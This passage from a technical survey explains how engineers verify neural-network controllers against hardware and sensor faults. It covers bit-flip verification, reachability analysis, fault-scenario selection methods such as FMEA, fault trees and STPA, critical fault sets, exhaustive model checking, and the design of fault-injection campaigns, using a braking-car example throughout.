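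Zhang and colleagues compared the range method with the naive method on digit networks with up to 6 million parameters, sampling parameters from every layer. The range method cut graphics-processor time from about 488 hours to about 15 for 8-bit networks, with practically no loss of precision, and from 73 hours to 14 for 4-bit networks. It proved between 95% and 99% of the sampled parameters safe, depending on the number of inverted bits and the size of the input set.

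That does not mean 95% of networks are safe, because a single dangerous parameter is enough to refute the theorem. The results for whole networks make the difference plain:

| Networks | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 8-bit | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Small digit networks, 8-bit, single images, one inverted bit | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
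| Digit networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer, 4- and 8-bit | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |

The ACAS Xu tasks use retrained networks and only properties that had already been proved for the undamaged versions. Each task allows up to one, two or four flipped bits in any one parameter. In the groups of tasks that Zhang and colleagues report, the range method proved at least 98% of the parameters safe on average, yet four out of five tasks ended with a counterexample. Size alone does not explain which networks tolerate bit flips. Of two digit-recognition networks with about 50,000 parameters each, one tolerated any single flip for all 20 test images and the other for none.

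A counterexample is still useful to a designer. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the parameters that the tool cannot prove safe, which can be a tiny fraction of the total.

The method assumes that all the flipped bits are in one parameter. Zhang and colleagues have not tested it on 32-bit floating-point networks, where flipping an exponent bit can change a weight so much that the resulting range may be too wide to prove much. Networks that process images often reuse one stored weight at many positions. The tool can treat an error in such a weight as a single fault, but each use of the weight makes the bounds somewhat less precise.

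Uncertain weights are also mathematically harder to deal with than uncertain inputs, because a neuron's sum then contains products of two unknowns instead of products of a constant and an unknown. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) shows that without activation functions, standard verification problems can be solved in polynomial time. If the weights can vary, even within very narrow ranges, verification becomes, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

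Single bit flips avoid this because there are finitely many of them, and each one gives a network with constant weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem they study is NP-complete, like ordinary verification of ReLU networks. Wurm's result is more relevant to faults in which many weights drift at once, as they might in an analogue chip.

### Carrying a set of states through the loop

BFAVerifier's theorem is still open-loop. A closed-loop verifier can start with a set of possible states, bound the commands the network may output for any state in that set, and compute where those commands can take the system by the next control cycle. It then repeats this from the new set. A bounded sensor error is easy to include because it only enlarges the set of inputs the network may receive.

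Suppose the braking car gets a reading every 0.05 seconds with an error of up to 2 m, and its brakes act at once. If it is moving at 20 m/s and the obstacle is between 31.5 and 32 m away, the estimated distance is between 29.5 and 34 m, so the car may or may not start to brake. If it doesn't brake, it will be between 30.5 and 31 m away at the next reading, still at 20 m/s. If it brakes, it will be between 30.51 and 31.01 m away at 19.6 m/s. A simple verifier encloses both cases in one box, with a distance between 30.5 and 31.01 m and a speed between 19.6 and 20 m/s, and continues from there.

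The box contains states that cannot occur, such as 30.5 m at 19.6 m/s. Including them keeps the proof sound but makes the bounds looser, and this looseness can grow with every step. A hand calculation can show that the car always starts its final braking more than 27 m from the obstacle and stops with at least 2 m to spare, but a verifier with loose boxes might fail to prove this.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition between tools for such problems. One of the competition's 12 benchmarks resembles the braking car. A car follows another that suddenly slows down, and a network sets the follower's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The tools have to prove that for 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds. One of the four tools, immrax, currently treats the network as responding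 continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so its results depend on a stronger assumption about timing.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) model the controller's estimate of the state as the true state plus an error, which can take any value within its bounds at any moment. Working backwards from failure, they compute how close to failure the worst sequence of errors can bring the system from each state on a grid. A starting state is safe if the system avoids failure even under that worst sequence.

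Lin and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose error bounds wide enough to cover a given share of them. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds when the bounds covered 99.68% of the errors, but not when they covered 99.7%. All of these errors came from a working camera, so errors from a faulty one could easily exceed the bounds. "Not safe" means that some sequence of errors within the bounds, possibly an unlikely one, drives the aircraft off the runway.

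Random trials are a poor substitute for this calculation. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs of an obstacle-avoiding rover, with random errors, from every starting state on the grid. Their estimate of the danger zone left out many states that the calculation had shown to be unsafe, even though it had stopped changing after about a tenth of the runs and might have looked complete.

The method is also tighter than NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses states in simple shapes. On a simplified rover problem, the region NNV 2.0 marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 times as large as the method's for a look-ahead of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

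### Which faults fit into a set

Reachability analysis suits faults that engineers can describe as a modest range of values, such as a constant sensor offset of up to half a metre, a small and slow drift, or weak brakes. If the braking car's deceleration may be anywhere between 6 and 8 m/s², the analysis correctly fails to prove the car safe. The range has to match the fault, however. One competition benchmark disturbs a vehicle's acceleration, but by at most 0.0001 in either direction.

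The analysis can also cover a short freeze by treating it as an error that grows with time. Lin and colleagues' rover navigates by camera, and in the dark its error grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. They used the analysis to calculate how long it can safely drive without them. For the braking car, a frozen image adds 20 m of error per second. After 0.2 seconds the total error is at most 2 + 4 = 6 m, so the car might not brake until the obstacle is 24 m away, as in the collision above.

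This helps less the longer the fault lasts. If nothing limits the freeze, the possible error grows until it covers every distance, and the analysis can no longer exclude a collision. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always choose bounds wide enough to contain every error, but wider bounds make the result more pessimistic. For a camera that goes black, the bounds might have to include everything from "no obstacle" to "obstacle touching the bumper", and then no controller that relies on the estimate alone could pass the test.

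Faults with a definite structure, such as a frozen camera, are difficult for a different reason. A model that allows any error of up to 6 m in either direction at each moment includes estimates that jump by 12 m from one cycle to the next. A frozen camera doesn't produce such jumps, so a collision that requires them is a false alarm. To exclude these false alarms, the model has to store what the camera last showed, and each stored number adds a dimension to the state. The rover's grid has 100 points in each of four dimensions, or 100 million in all. Adding three dimensions for a frozen position and heading would raise this to 100 trillion.

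Discrete faults, such as a camera freezing, multiply the number of cases to verify. In five seconds of driving with 20 readings a second, a freeze can start at any of 100 readings. If a brake fault can also start at any of them, there are 10,000 combinations. The verifier can analyse each one separately or merge them into one large set, which may make the proof fail. Model checkers can explore many such combinations exhaustively, but usually only after engineers have simplified the system. A simulator can reproduce a freeze exactly by repeating an image, without using bounds, but each run covers only one onset, one duration and one operating condition.

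## How fault scenarios are chosen and what "all of them" means

Each simulation covers one fault scenario, so a campaign of simulations can reveal only the dangers that its scenarios contain. Engineers find scenarios by working forward from parts that can fail, working back from the accident they want to prevent, studying past failures, and having programs generate or search for scenarios. Each method tends to miss scenarios that another might find.

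### Working forward from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole system. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes FMEA as a seven-stage procedure, usually for a team from several disciplines. For the braking car's camera, the list might include "no image", "repeated image" and "image with a stripe". Engineers then fill in the remaining details of each scenario, such as when the fault starts.

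Published catalogues can save some of this work. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed the research on cameras, lidars and radars and released a toolkit of 94 routines that imitate disturbances in recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. With four levels of severity, these give up to 376 variants, not counting different onset times. The catalogue includes fog and glare, which Possenti and colleagues note are not sensor faults in ISO's strict sense. In a fault scenario, they would belong to the operating condition.

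FMEA analyses one part at a time, so it mostly leaves out combinations of faults. Possenti and colleagues found no systematic catalogue of how different sensor faults interact. FMEA also assumes that hazards start with a failure. *UniSTPA* (2025), a framework for analysing self-driving systems, criticises it for missing hazards that arise from interactions between components, such as the ACAS Xu networks steering a working aircraft back into another's path.

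A list can also describe faults at the wrong level of detail. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), a fault injector for neural network hardware, addresses the common shortcut of inverting a single bit of a layer's output in software. In real hardware, one inverted bit in a register can cause errors in many output bits, so the shortcut misses much of the effect a single fault can have.

### Working back from the hazard

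Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that can cause harm, and works back to its possible causes. Suppose the designers of the braking car add a radar, and the car now brakes as soon as either the camera estimate or the radar reading reaches 30 m. An analyst might write the causes of a collision as

collision = (camera late AND radar late) OR command lost OR brakes weak

This gives three scenarios to simulate. The analyst then breaks each term down. "Camera late" might come from a frozen image, an overloaded processor or a power failure. If the radar uses the same power supply and the car keeps relying on the last readings, a power failure makes both sensors late at once. A single fault then causes the collision, even though the formula seems to require two.

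A fault tree contains only the causes the analyst thinks of. A plain AND gate also leaves out timing, so it treats two sensors that freeze together just before the car should brake the same as two that freeze a minute apart.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also works backwards, but it starts from unsafe commands instead of broken parts. As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, analysts ask what happens if the controller omits a command, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for the wrong length of time. For the braking car, the brake command could be missing, be given on an empty motorway, arrive half a second late or end before the car has stopped. All of these can happen when no part is broken, so STPA can find hazards that FMEA misses.

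STPA can produce long lists even for small systems. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 commands, which can yield 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that lead to them. *UniSTPA* notes that existing methods treat a neural network as a single black box. The analysis may then produce a scenario such as "the distance estimate is too large" without identifying which weight or circuit could cause it, so engineers also need a forward analysis of the hardware to identify the cause.

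### Learning from past failures

*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied bug reports from 2016 to 2019 for ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source control programs for drones. Of 394 reports, it kept 215 after removing duplicates, vague reports and other unsuitable cases. Mishandled sensor failures accounted for 20% of the bugs but 40% of those that caused crashes. Slightly fewer than half of these sensor bugs appeared under default settings. The others needed particular hardware or conditions such as wind, so a campaign that injected the right fault without them could have missed the bug.

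An accident can suggest a fault scenario even if no component failed. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* discusses a fatal crash in which the car a Tesla was following changed lanes, and the Tesla recognised the vehicle now ahead of it too late. The cause was a design problem, but a fault that delayed perception could have the same result. The paper's fault injector can recreate such situations.

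Unlike a brainstormed list, field data shows that a failure is realistic. But it covers only failures that people noticed and reported, in designs that were already in use. A new camera has no field data, and a fault that occurs once in a billion hours may never appear in the records of a small fleet.

### Generating and searching for scenarios

Language models can now help choose fault scenarios. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* starts from written safety requirements, such as how a car must respond if its throttle and brake actuators fail together. A language model classifies each requirement as concerning sensors or actuators, then selects which of them should fail. On sensor requirements, the best model's selections had an F1 score of 97.5%, a measure that both missing and unnecessary selections reduce. An engineer still chooses when the fault begins. Because the faults are drawn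 from the requirements, any that the requirements' writers overlooked are unlikely to be tested.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) automates a later step, writing the test program. A user supplies a driving situation and specifies a fault's type, timing and severity. A language model writes a new version of the situation that includes the fault's effects. The program can run on a hardware-in-the-loop system, in which the real driving computer controls a simulated car.

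To train the language model, Yuan and Kurdahi had it write programs for 600 combinations of driving situation and fault. A second model compared videos of these programs running with videos of tests that engineers had prepared by hand. If the driving situation had changed too much, or the fault had no relevant effect on safety, the language model received feedback and tried again. The corrected programs became its training data, and it now writes a test in one pass.

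They evaluated it on 200 other combinations. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules, 96% of the programs compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. The corresponding share for a language model without this training was about 55%. They also compared how often the car completed its task when the camera lost 10% of its images:

| Manoeuvre | Hand-prepared tests | FaultGene tests |
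|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Sharp turn | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Overtaking | 54.6% | 62.3% |

The generated tests correctly identify overtaking as the most vulnerable manoeuvre, but they make it look about eight percentage points safer than it is. This makes them more useful for finding weak spots than for estimating risk. The training feedback can move other vehicles as well as adjust the fault, so the original situation may differ from the faulty run in more than the fault. A fair comparison needs a reference run of the new situation with the fault removed.

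Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts the time needed to prepare tests for one type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The simulations take as long as before, so a campaign with 20 fault types and 1,000 runs would still take about 203 hours, down from 440. The user has to specify the faults, because FaultGene does not discover them.

Search programs choose among scenarios that someone has already defined. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* started with 98,400 faults that set outputs of a driving system's software modules to extreme values at particular moments. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, so the paper used a statistical model to predict which faults would use up the car's safety margin, the difference between the distance it could travel without a collision and the distance it needed to stop. The model picked out 561 faults in less than four hours,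 and 460 of them were hazardous in simulation, whereas several weeks of random injection had found none. However, a fault that such a model wrongly predicts to be harmless is never simulated.

### One fault at a time

Fault lists stay short mainly because engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time. Suppose a system has ten parts with three failure modes each. That gives 30 single faults. There are 45 ways to choose two parts and nine ways to combine their failure modes, so there are 405 pairs. If each fault can also start at any of 100 moments, the numbers grow quickly:

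| Faults at once | Combinations | With 100 onsets per fault | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 2 | 405 | 4,050,000 | 7.7 years |
| 3 | 3,240 | 3.24 billion | about 6,200 years |

A probability argument also supports this single-fault hypothesis. If each of the ten parts fails on one trip in 10,000, independently of the others, about one trip in 1,000 includes a fault, but only about one in 2.2 million includes two.

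The argument does not hold if failures are not independent or if faults go unnoticed. If the radar fails and nobody notices for a thousand trips, a frozen camera on any of those trips produces the dangerous pair of faults. Engineers therefore have to justify the single-fault hypothesis with separate power supplies, regular checks and similar measures.

Under the Finnish nuclear rules described in *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking* (Pakonen and Buzhinsky, 2019), a ventilation failure that disables several control devices counts as a single failure, and the plant has to tolerate it. *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2019) describes a stricter rule for a reactor's protection system, called N+2, which requires the system to work even if one component fails while another is out of service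 for maintenance.

Single-fault tests can be a poor guide to the effect of several faults at once. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* (2025), Nabil, Saied and colleagues injected faults into NVDLA, Nvidia's circuit design for running neural networks. The circuit ran a network that classifies small photographs. Single faults in critical signals reduced the network's accuracy by about 10%, but 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. They describe multiple faults as the more realistic case. That is plausible if one cause, such as a voltage drop, disturbs many signals, but a test should then choose signals that such a cause would affect together.

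Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025), in *Late Breaking Result*, found the same trend in a version of NVDLA with 64 multipliers. In 210 experiments, accuracy fell as they made more multipliers faulty. With only one faulty multiplier, the accuracy loss depended on which one it was, with no clear pattern, so testing a few of them would not have shown the largest loss.

Masar and colleagues' platform is fast enough to test combinations of faults as well as single ones. It processes 217 images per second, so a standard test set of 10,000 images takes 46 seconds. They forced a multiplier's output to 0, 1 or −1, which gives 192 single faults that the platform could test in about two and a half hours. All 18,144 pairs would take almost ten days, and all triples about 600 days. There are so few scenarios because the faults are permanent and the images are independent of each other, so the time at which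 a fault starts doesn't need to be varied. For a moving car it does, and testing even all pairs quickly becomes impractical.

### Critical fault sets

Many combinations add nothing to what a smaller one has already shown. If weak brakes alone cause a collision, engineers learn little from simulating weak brakes with a frozen camera. Habermaier (2016), in *Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models*, calls a set of faults critical if the hazard can occur without any fault from outside the set. A critical set is minimal if no smaller part of it is critical. For the car with a camera and a radar, the minimal critical sets are {command lost}, {brakes weak} and {camera late, radar late}.

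In the definition, "can occur" means that the faults in a set are permitted but not required to happen. Any set that contains a critical set is therefore critical, because the extra faults need not occur. A search can therefore start with no faults, continue with single faults and then pairs, and skip every combination that contains a critical set it has already found.

Habermaier's example is a pressure tank. A controller stops the pump when a sensor reports that the tank is full, and a timer is the backup in case the sensor fails. The "full" sensor, the "empty" sensor, the pump and the timer can each fail, which makes 16 possible sets of faults, including the empty set. The tank bursts only if both the "full" sensor and the timer fail, and the search finds this after checking 13 sets. For the hazard that the tank runs empty, two single faults are critical, and the search checks only 6 sets.

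How much this saves depends on the system. In the example with ten parts, if every failure mode of two parts is critical on its own, the number of pairs to check drops from 405 to 252. In the worst case, n faults require 2ⁿ checks, or about a billion for 30 faults. But the search can stop after checking the pairs, and every set it has found by then is minimal.

If the empty set is critical, the hazard can occur without any fault, so the design itself is unsafe. Otherwise, designers can use the complete list of minimal critical sets to prevent the hazard. If at least one fault from each set never occurs, the hazard cannot occur. This guarantee covers only the faults in the model.

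Habermaier uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to decide whether a set of faults is critical. In ordinary simulation, one collision shows that a set is critical, but a run without a collision does not show that it is safe, because the same faults might cause a collision if they started a moment later.

Simulations also force each fault to occur, so adding one fault can hide the danger of another. For example, if the camera freezes and the processor mistakenly commands full braking 40 m from the obstacle, the car stops safely, although the freeze alone might have caused a collision. Engineers should therefore simulate each fault alone even when the combination is safe.

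Taylor and colleagues use a similar rule in their drone tester, also called Avis. Once a sensor failure has exposed a bug, the program does not test the same failure at the same moment combined with other failures. They also use symmetry to reduce the number of cases. If a drone has one main compass and two identical backups, it makes no difference which backup fails, so 21 cases become 5. Buzhinsky and Pakonen also use symmetry, since their reactor protection system has four identical divisions and they need to model failures in only one.

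### When the fault starts

Even with a complete list of faults, a campaign can miss a danger if it starts the faults at the wrong times. In the earlier collision, for example, the braking car had no radar and overestimated the distance by 2 m, and its camera froze for 0.2 seconds. Without the freeze, it would have braked at 28 m.

A freeze that starts at 29.5 m ends at 25.5 m, and the car stops just in time. If it starts at 28.5 m, it ends at 24.5 m and the car hits the obstacle. Only freezes that start between 29 m and 28 m, in the last 0.05 seconds before the car would have braked, are harmful.

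Suppose engineers test fault onsets 0.5 seconds apart, which puts them 10 m apart. If their position relative to the obstacle is random, there is a one in ten chance that an onset falls within the dangerous metre. The other nine times out of ten, the engineers find no collision even though the design is unsafe.

In this example, the length of the dangerous window is the length of the freeze minus the tolerable 0.15 seconds. The window is 0.35 seconds for a half-second freeze, but only 0.01 seconds for a 0.16-second freeze. Evenly spaced onsets are therefore most likely to miss faults that are only slightly too long. A better approach is to calculate when the car should brake and start the faults just before that moment.

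Taylor and colleagues found a similar window in a real drone program. If the drone's motion sensors failed during a landing, the program switched to satellite navigation and tried to fly home. This is safe at normal altitude, but satellite navigation measures height too imprecisely for flight near the ground, so the drone crashed if the sensors failed when it was less than 2 m up.

Any combination of seven sensors can fail, which gives 127 possibilities, and the program reads the sensors at least a thousand times a second. That makes more than 100,000 cases for every second of flight, too many to test them all. Avis therefore concentrates on moments when the drone changes mode, for example from flying to landing, because different parts of the program take over then. It found ten previously unknown bugs in the two drone programs. When Taylor and colleagues put five known bugs back in, Avis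 found all of them, while a method that predicts promising injections from past results found none.

This strategy may take a long time to reach a fault that is dangerous only in the middle of a mode. Avis also simulates only faults in which a sensor stops working, reports its failure and never recovers, so it cannot test what happens if a sensor sticks at a plausible value.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same principle to wrong route commands. Its faults start near checkpoints and the borders of restricted areas, where a wrong command has immediate consequences. Each scenario also specifies the hazard the fault should cause, which connects the forward and backward routes.

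### Three meanings of "all"

"All fault scenarios" can mean different things, one of which is every scenario on a list. Nabil and colleagues also tested a small communication circuit, for which a safety-analysis tool had selected 41 critical signals. They held each signal at 0 and then at 1, which made 82 scenarios, and they could run all of them. The result doesn't show what happens if a different signal fails, or if one of the 41 fails only briefly.

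"All" can also mean every point of a grid. Engineers choose several values for each entry of the scenario and run every combination, so ten onsets, five durations and four speeds give 200 runs. The values between grid points remain untested and can include failures, as with the half-second spacing in the braking example.

A digital circuit, by contrast, works in separate clock cycles and has a finite number of places where a bit can flip, so a grid of every cycle and every place covers every case in which one bit flips during a particular calculation. Such grids are usually too large to run in full. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), on a neural network chip for satellites, randomly selected 100,000 combinations of time and place and injected one fault per run.

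In its strongest sense, "all fault scenarios" means every behaviour that the fault model allows. A faulty part may then behave differently at every step, and the claim covers every such sequence.

### Exhaustive fault simulation

In 2004, Steiner, Rushby and colleagues achieved this strongest form for a communication network in *Model Checking a Fault-Tolerant Startup Algorithm*. They called the method "exhaustive fault simulation", although it uses a model checker instead of separate runs. The network belongs to the Time-Triggered Architecture, a system for connecting safety-critical computers in cars and aircraft. Its computers, called nodes, take turns sending messages on a fixed timetable divided into slots. Two hubs relay every message, so that messages still get through if one hub fails. When the system is switched on, the nodes do not yet agree on the current slot, and the start-up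 algorithm has to synchronize them.

The fault hypothesis allows one faulty component. If it is a node, it can do one of six things on each hub in every slot: send nothing, send noise, or send one of two kinds of message with correct or incorrect content. With two hubs, that makes 6 × 6 = 36 combinations per slot. Steiner and colleagues could restrict these by setting a "fault degree" from 1, where a faulty node can only stay silent, to 6, where it can produce any of the 36 combinations in any slot.

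With four nodes, startup takes at most 23 slots, so a faulty node can behave in 36²³, or about 6 × 10³⁵, different ways. A simulator that completed a billion runs a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ years to try them all for a single pattern of switch-on times. There are 32⁵, or about 33 million, such patterns, because the four nodes and one hub can each start in any of 32 slots.

The model checker avoids this because many histories lead to the same state. If two sequences of faulty messages leave the nodes and hubs in the same condition, everything that can happen afterwards is also the same, so the checker needs to explore that state only once. For four nodes, the model had about 5 × 10¹¹ reachable states. The checker represented large sets of these states with compact logical formulas, so it did not have to visit them one by one.

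At fault degree 6, the checker took about four minutes to prove that active nodes always agree on the current slot. Proving that every working node eventually becomes active took 21 minutes, or about eleven and a half hours with five nodes. Designers could use the lower fault degrees for quick checks while they were changing the algorithm, and the highest for the final proof.

One of these checks settled whether the algorithm needed a mechanism called the "big bang", which makes each node ignore the content of the first start-up message it receives. Without the mechanism, the model checker found this sequence:

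1. Nodes 2 and 3 switch on one slot apart.
2. Their waiting times end together, and both send a start-up message.
3. The working hub picks node 2's message and forwards it to all nodes and to the faulty hub.
4. The faulty hub picks node 3's message, but forwards it only to the working hub.
5. Nodes 1 and 4 receive only node 2's message, adopt its timing and become active.
6. The working hub has seen two conflicting messages, so it does not join them.

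Some nodes are now active on the faulty hub while the working hub is out of sync. The faulty hub can hide their messages from the other nodes, which may then start up separately, leaving two groups that have not detected each other. With the big bang, nodes 1 and 4 would not have relied on the first message, because it might have been part of a collision.

An engineer would be unlikely to include this scenario in a list of faults, because it requires a particular difference in switch-on times and a hub that forwards one message to exactly the wrong recipient. An FMEA might well include "hub forwards messages selectively", but the danger depends on when that happens and what the working parts are doing at the time.

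Even this analysis covers all behaviours only within a simplified model. Steiner and colleagues treated each slot as indivisible and could not prove that this simplification was harmless. To gain confidence, they removed protective mechanisms from the model and confirmed that the checker found the expected failures. They also excluded cases where nodes start while only the faulty hub is running, because designers can prevent them by switching the hubs on first.

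### Why the method is hard to extend

Steiner and colleagues first tried a model with continuous time, but it could handle only a few simple kinds of fault. A car adds continuous position and speed, which makes it much less likely that different histories lead to the same state. A freeze of 0.20 seconds leaves the braking car 0.2 m further from the obstacle than a freeze of 0.21 seconds, so the checker has to follow the two cases separately. Engineers can merge them by rounding the positions, but they have to show that the rounding doesn't make the checker miss a collision.

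A neural network adds an enormous number of possible inputs. A node in the start-up model receives a few kinds of message, whereas even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible values. Compact formulas also help less with a neural network. Binary decision diagrams, the type that Steiner and colleagues used, can grow exponentially when representing multiplication, and a network consists largely of multiplications.

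Faults make verification difficult even in models without neural networks or physics. Pakonen and Buzhinsky report that published models with faults typically had about a million states, whereas the detailed control designs they check without faults often have 10²⁰ and sometimes 10³⁰. To add faults to a design of this size, they assumed that only one division fails and left out the reactor's physical response.

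Engineers can still exhaustively check the small discrete parts around a network, such as the logic that switches from the camera to the radar when the camera's timestamps become too old. The model then represents the network only as a range of possible outputs. Checking whether the car stops in time after the switch requires reachability analysis or simulation.

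## How one simulation is built and repeated

Engineers can blame a fault for a simulated collision only if nothing else of importance differed between the faulty run and the reference run. A common plan for such experiments goes back to *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990), which describes injecting physical faults into a prototype computer system. The plan has four parts, as Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, explain:

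- **Faults** are what the engineers inject.
- **Activations** are the inputs that exercise the system, and with it the fault.
- **Readouts** are the records of what the system did.
- **Measures** are the figures that engineers calculate from the other three.

For the braking car, the fault might be a half-second camera freeze that starts 31 m from the obstacle. The activation is the approach at 20 m/s on a dry road. The readouts are the images, distance estimates, brake commands and positions from every control cycle, and one measure is the share of runs that end in a collision. A log that contains only "collision" or "no collision" is enough to calculate that share, but not to find out why the car braked late. More detailed logs take time and memory, and Benso and Di Carlo (2011) warn in *The Art of Fault Injection* that logging must not disturb the timing of a real-time system.

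### The steps of a campaign

1. Fix the versions of the network, the surrounding software and the simulator.
2. Choose an operating condition and a random seed, the number from which the simulator generates sensor noise, traffic and other chance events.
3. Make the reference run and check that it is safe.
4. Restart from the same initial state and inject one fault scenario.
5. Confirm in the log that the fault took effect.
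6. Apply the outcome check and classify the run.
7. Undo every change that the fault or the run made.
8. Return to step 4 for the next scenario, or to step 2 for another seed or operating condition.

A reference run can be wrong. In *Are My Fault Campaigns Providing Accurate Results for ISO 26262 Certification?*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues began testing a Samsung chip design by replaying a recorded run without any fault. Every storage element should have held the same value as in the recording, but about 15% did not. Treating unknown values differently reduced this to 4.63%. Most of the remaining 37,546 deviations arose because the reset and clock signals changed at the same moment, which left their order to chance. They compared all the storage elements as well as the outputs, because a wrong stored value may have no effect at first but affect the chip later.

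Engineers can more easily confirm that a fault took effect if they generate all the faults in advance. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, which writes the location and bit position of every fault to a file before the campaign starts. A second file records each affected value before and after the change. Engineers can later run the same faults on an improved network.

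Skipping step 7 would turn single-fault runs into multiple-fault runs. If a program inverted a different weight bit in each run and never restored it, the network would have 100 wrong bits by the hundredth run.

Real hardware needs a more thorough reset. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, used a test bench of five computers. One computer received the faults, an identical one served as the reference, and a third compared their messages. Long fault-free runs had confirmed that identical computers on this bench produced identical messages. After an error, the third computer cut power to the faulty one, and a workstation reloaded that computer's software before the next run.

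### Classifying the outcome

Engineers commonly distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The effect disappears before the output | ReLU turns a wrong negative sum into 0 |
| Detected | A check notices the error | The estimate is infinite, and the software rejects it |
| Silently wrong output | The output is wrong and no check notices | The estimate is 1 m too large |
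| Unsafe system behaviour | The run fails the outcome check | The car hits the obstacle |

"Masked", "detected" and "silently wrong" describe the network's output, whereas "unsafe" describes the car. A campaign should record both, because neither determines the other.

Suppose the network's estimates are exact, so that the car normally brakes at 30 m and stops 5 m short of the obstacle. If a fault adds 1 m to a single estimate when the car should brake, the car brakes one control cycle later and stops 4 m short. The car is still safe, even though the output was silently wrong. If the software instead detects an infinite estimate and restarts the network, and the restart takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 6 m before braking and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The car can also crash when every estimate is correct if its brakes are weak.

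Comparing the faulty run's outputs with the reference run's is also misleading in a closed loop. Once the car brakes late, it is in a different place and its camera records different images, so even an intact network would give different estimates. To find the network's own errors, engineers can run an intact copy on the same images as the faulty one and let only the faulty one control the car. Gräfe and colleagues' tool supports this kind of comparison for sets of images. It runs the intact and faulty networks in step on each input, along with a version with added protection if required.

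### Paired runs and repeats

The reference run needs the same operating condition as the faulty run, because a fault's effect can depend on that condition. Suppose the camera freezes for 0.1 seconds just before the car would have braked, and a damp road reduces the deceleration from 8 to 7 m/s²:

| Road | No fault | 0.1-second freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Stops 5 m short | Stops 3 m short |
| Damp | Stops 1.4 m short | Hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |

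Neither the damp road nor the freeze causes a collision on its own. Engineers who had only the dry reference run and the damp faulty run could not tell whether the road or the freeze was responsible. On a wetter road, where the car decelerates at 6 m/s², it would crash even without a fault, so engineers could only learn from a faulty run whether the freeze makes the crash worse.

Using the same random seed for both runs in the comparison is meant to give them the same noise and traffic, but this can fail if the fault changes how many random numbers the program draws. For example, if one sequence supplies both the camera noise and the behaviour of other drivers, a camera that skips ten images uses fewer numbers, so the other drivers behave differently too. Using separate sequences for the camera and the traffic avoids this.

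Suppose engineers run 100 such pairs, and the car crashes in four reference runs and nine faulty runs. Both runs might crash in three pairs, only the faulty run in six, and only the reference run in one. The engineers would then examine the six pairs for a mechanism by which the fault causes a crash. A fault can also prevent a crash by luck, as in the one pair where only the reference run crashed, for instance by making the car brake early.

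In some simulators, the same seed does not guarantee the same result. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five runs of one situation with the same seed in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, so the collision was reproducible in this case, but the physics calculations then diverged and led to different scores.

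Differences can also arise earlier. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 repetitions of one driving simulation, which varied even without sensor noise. One cause was that the software modules did not wait for each other, so small variations in computing time affected the result. The controller can also be random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a lift system whose controller assigns lifts by randomised search, so it may decide differently each time even though the simulator is deterministic.

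Because of this variation, a difference between one reference run and one faulty run may not be caused by the fault. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to telling whether a test has exposed a deliberate change in driving software. Engineers therefore have to repeat both runs and compare the two groups of results.

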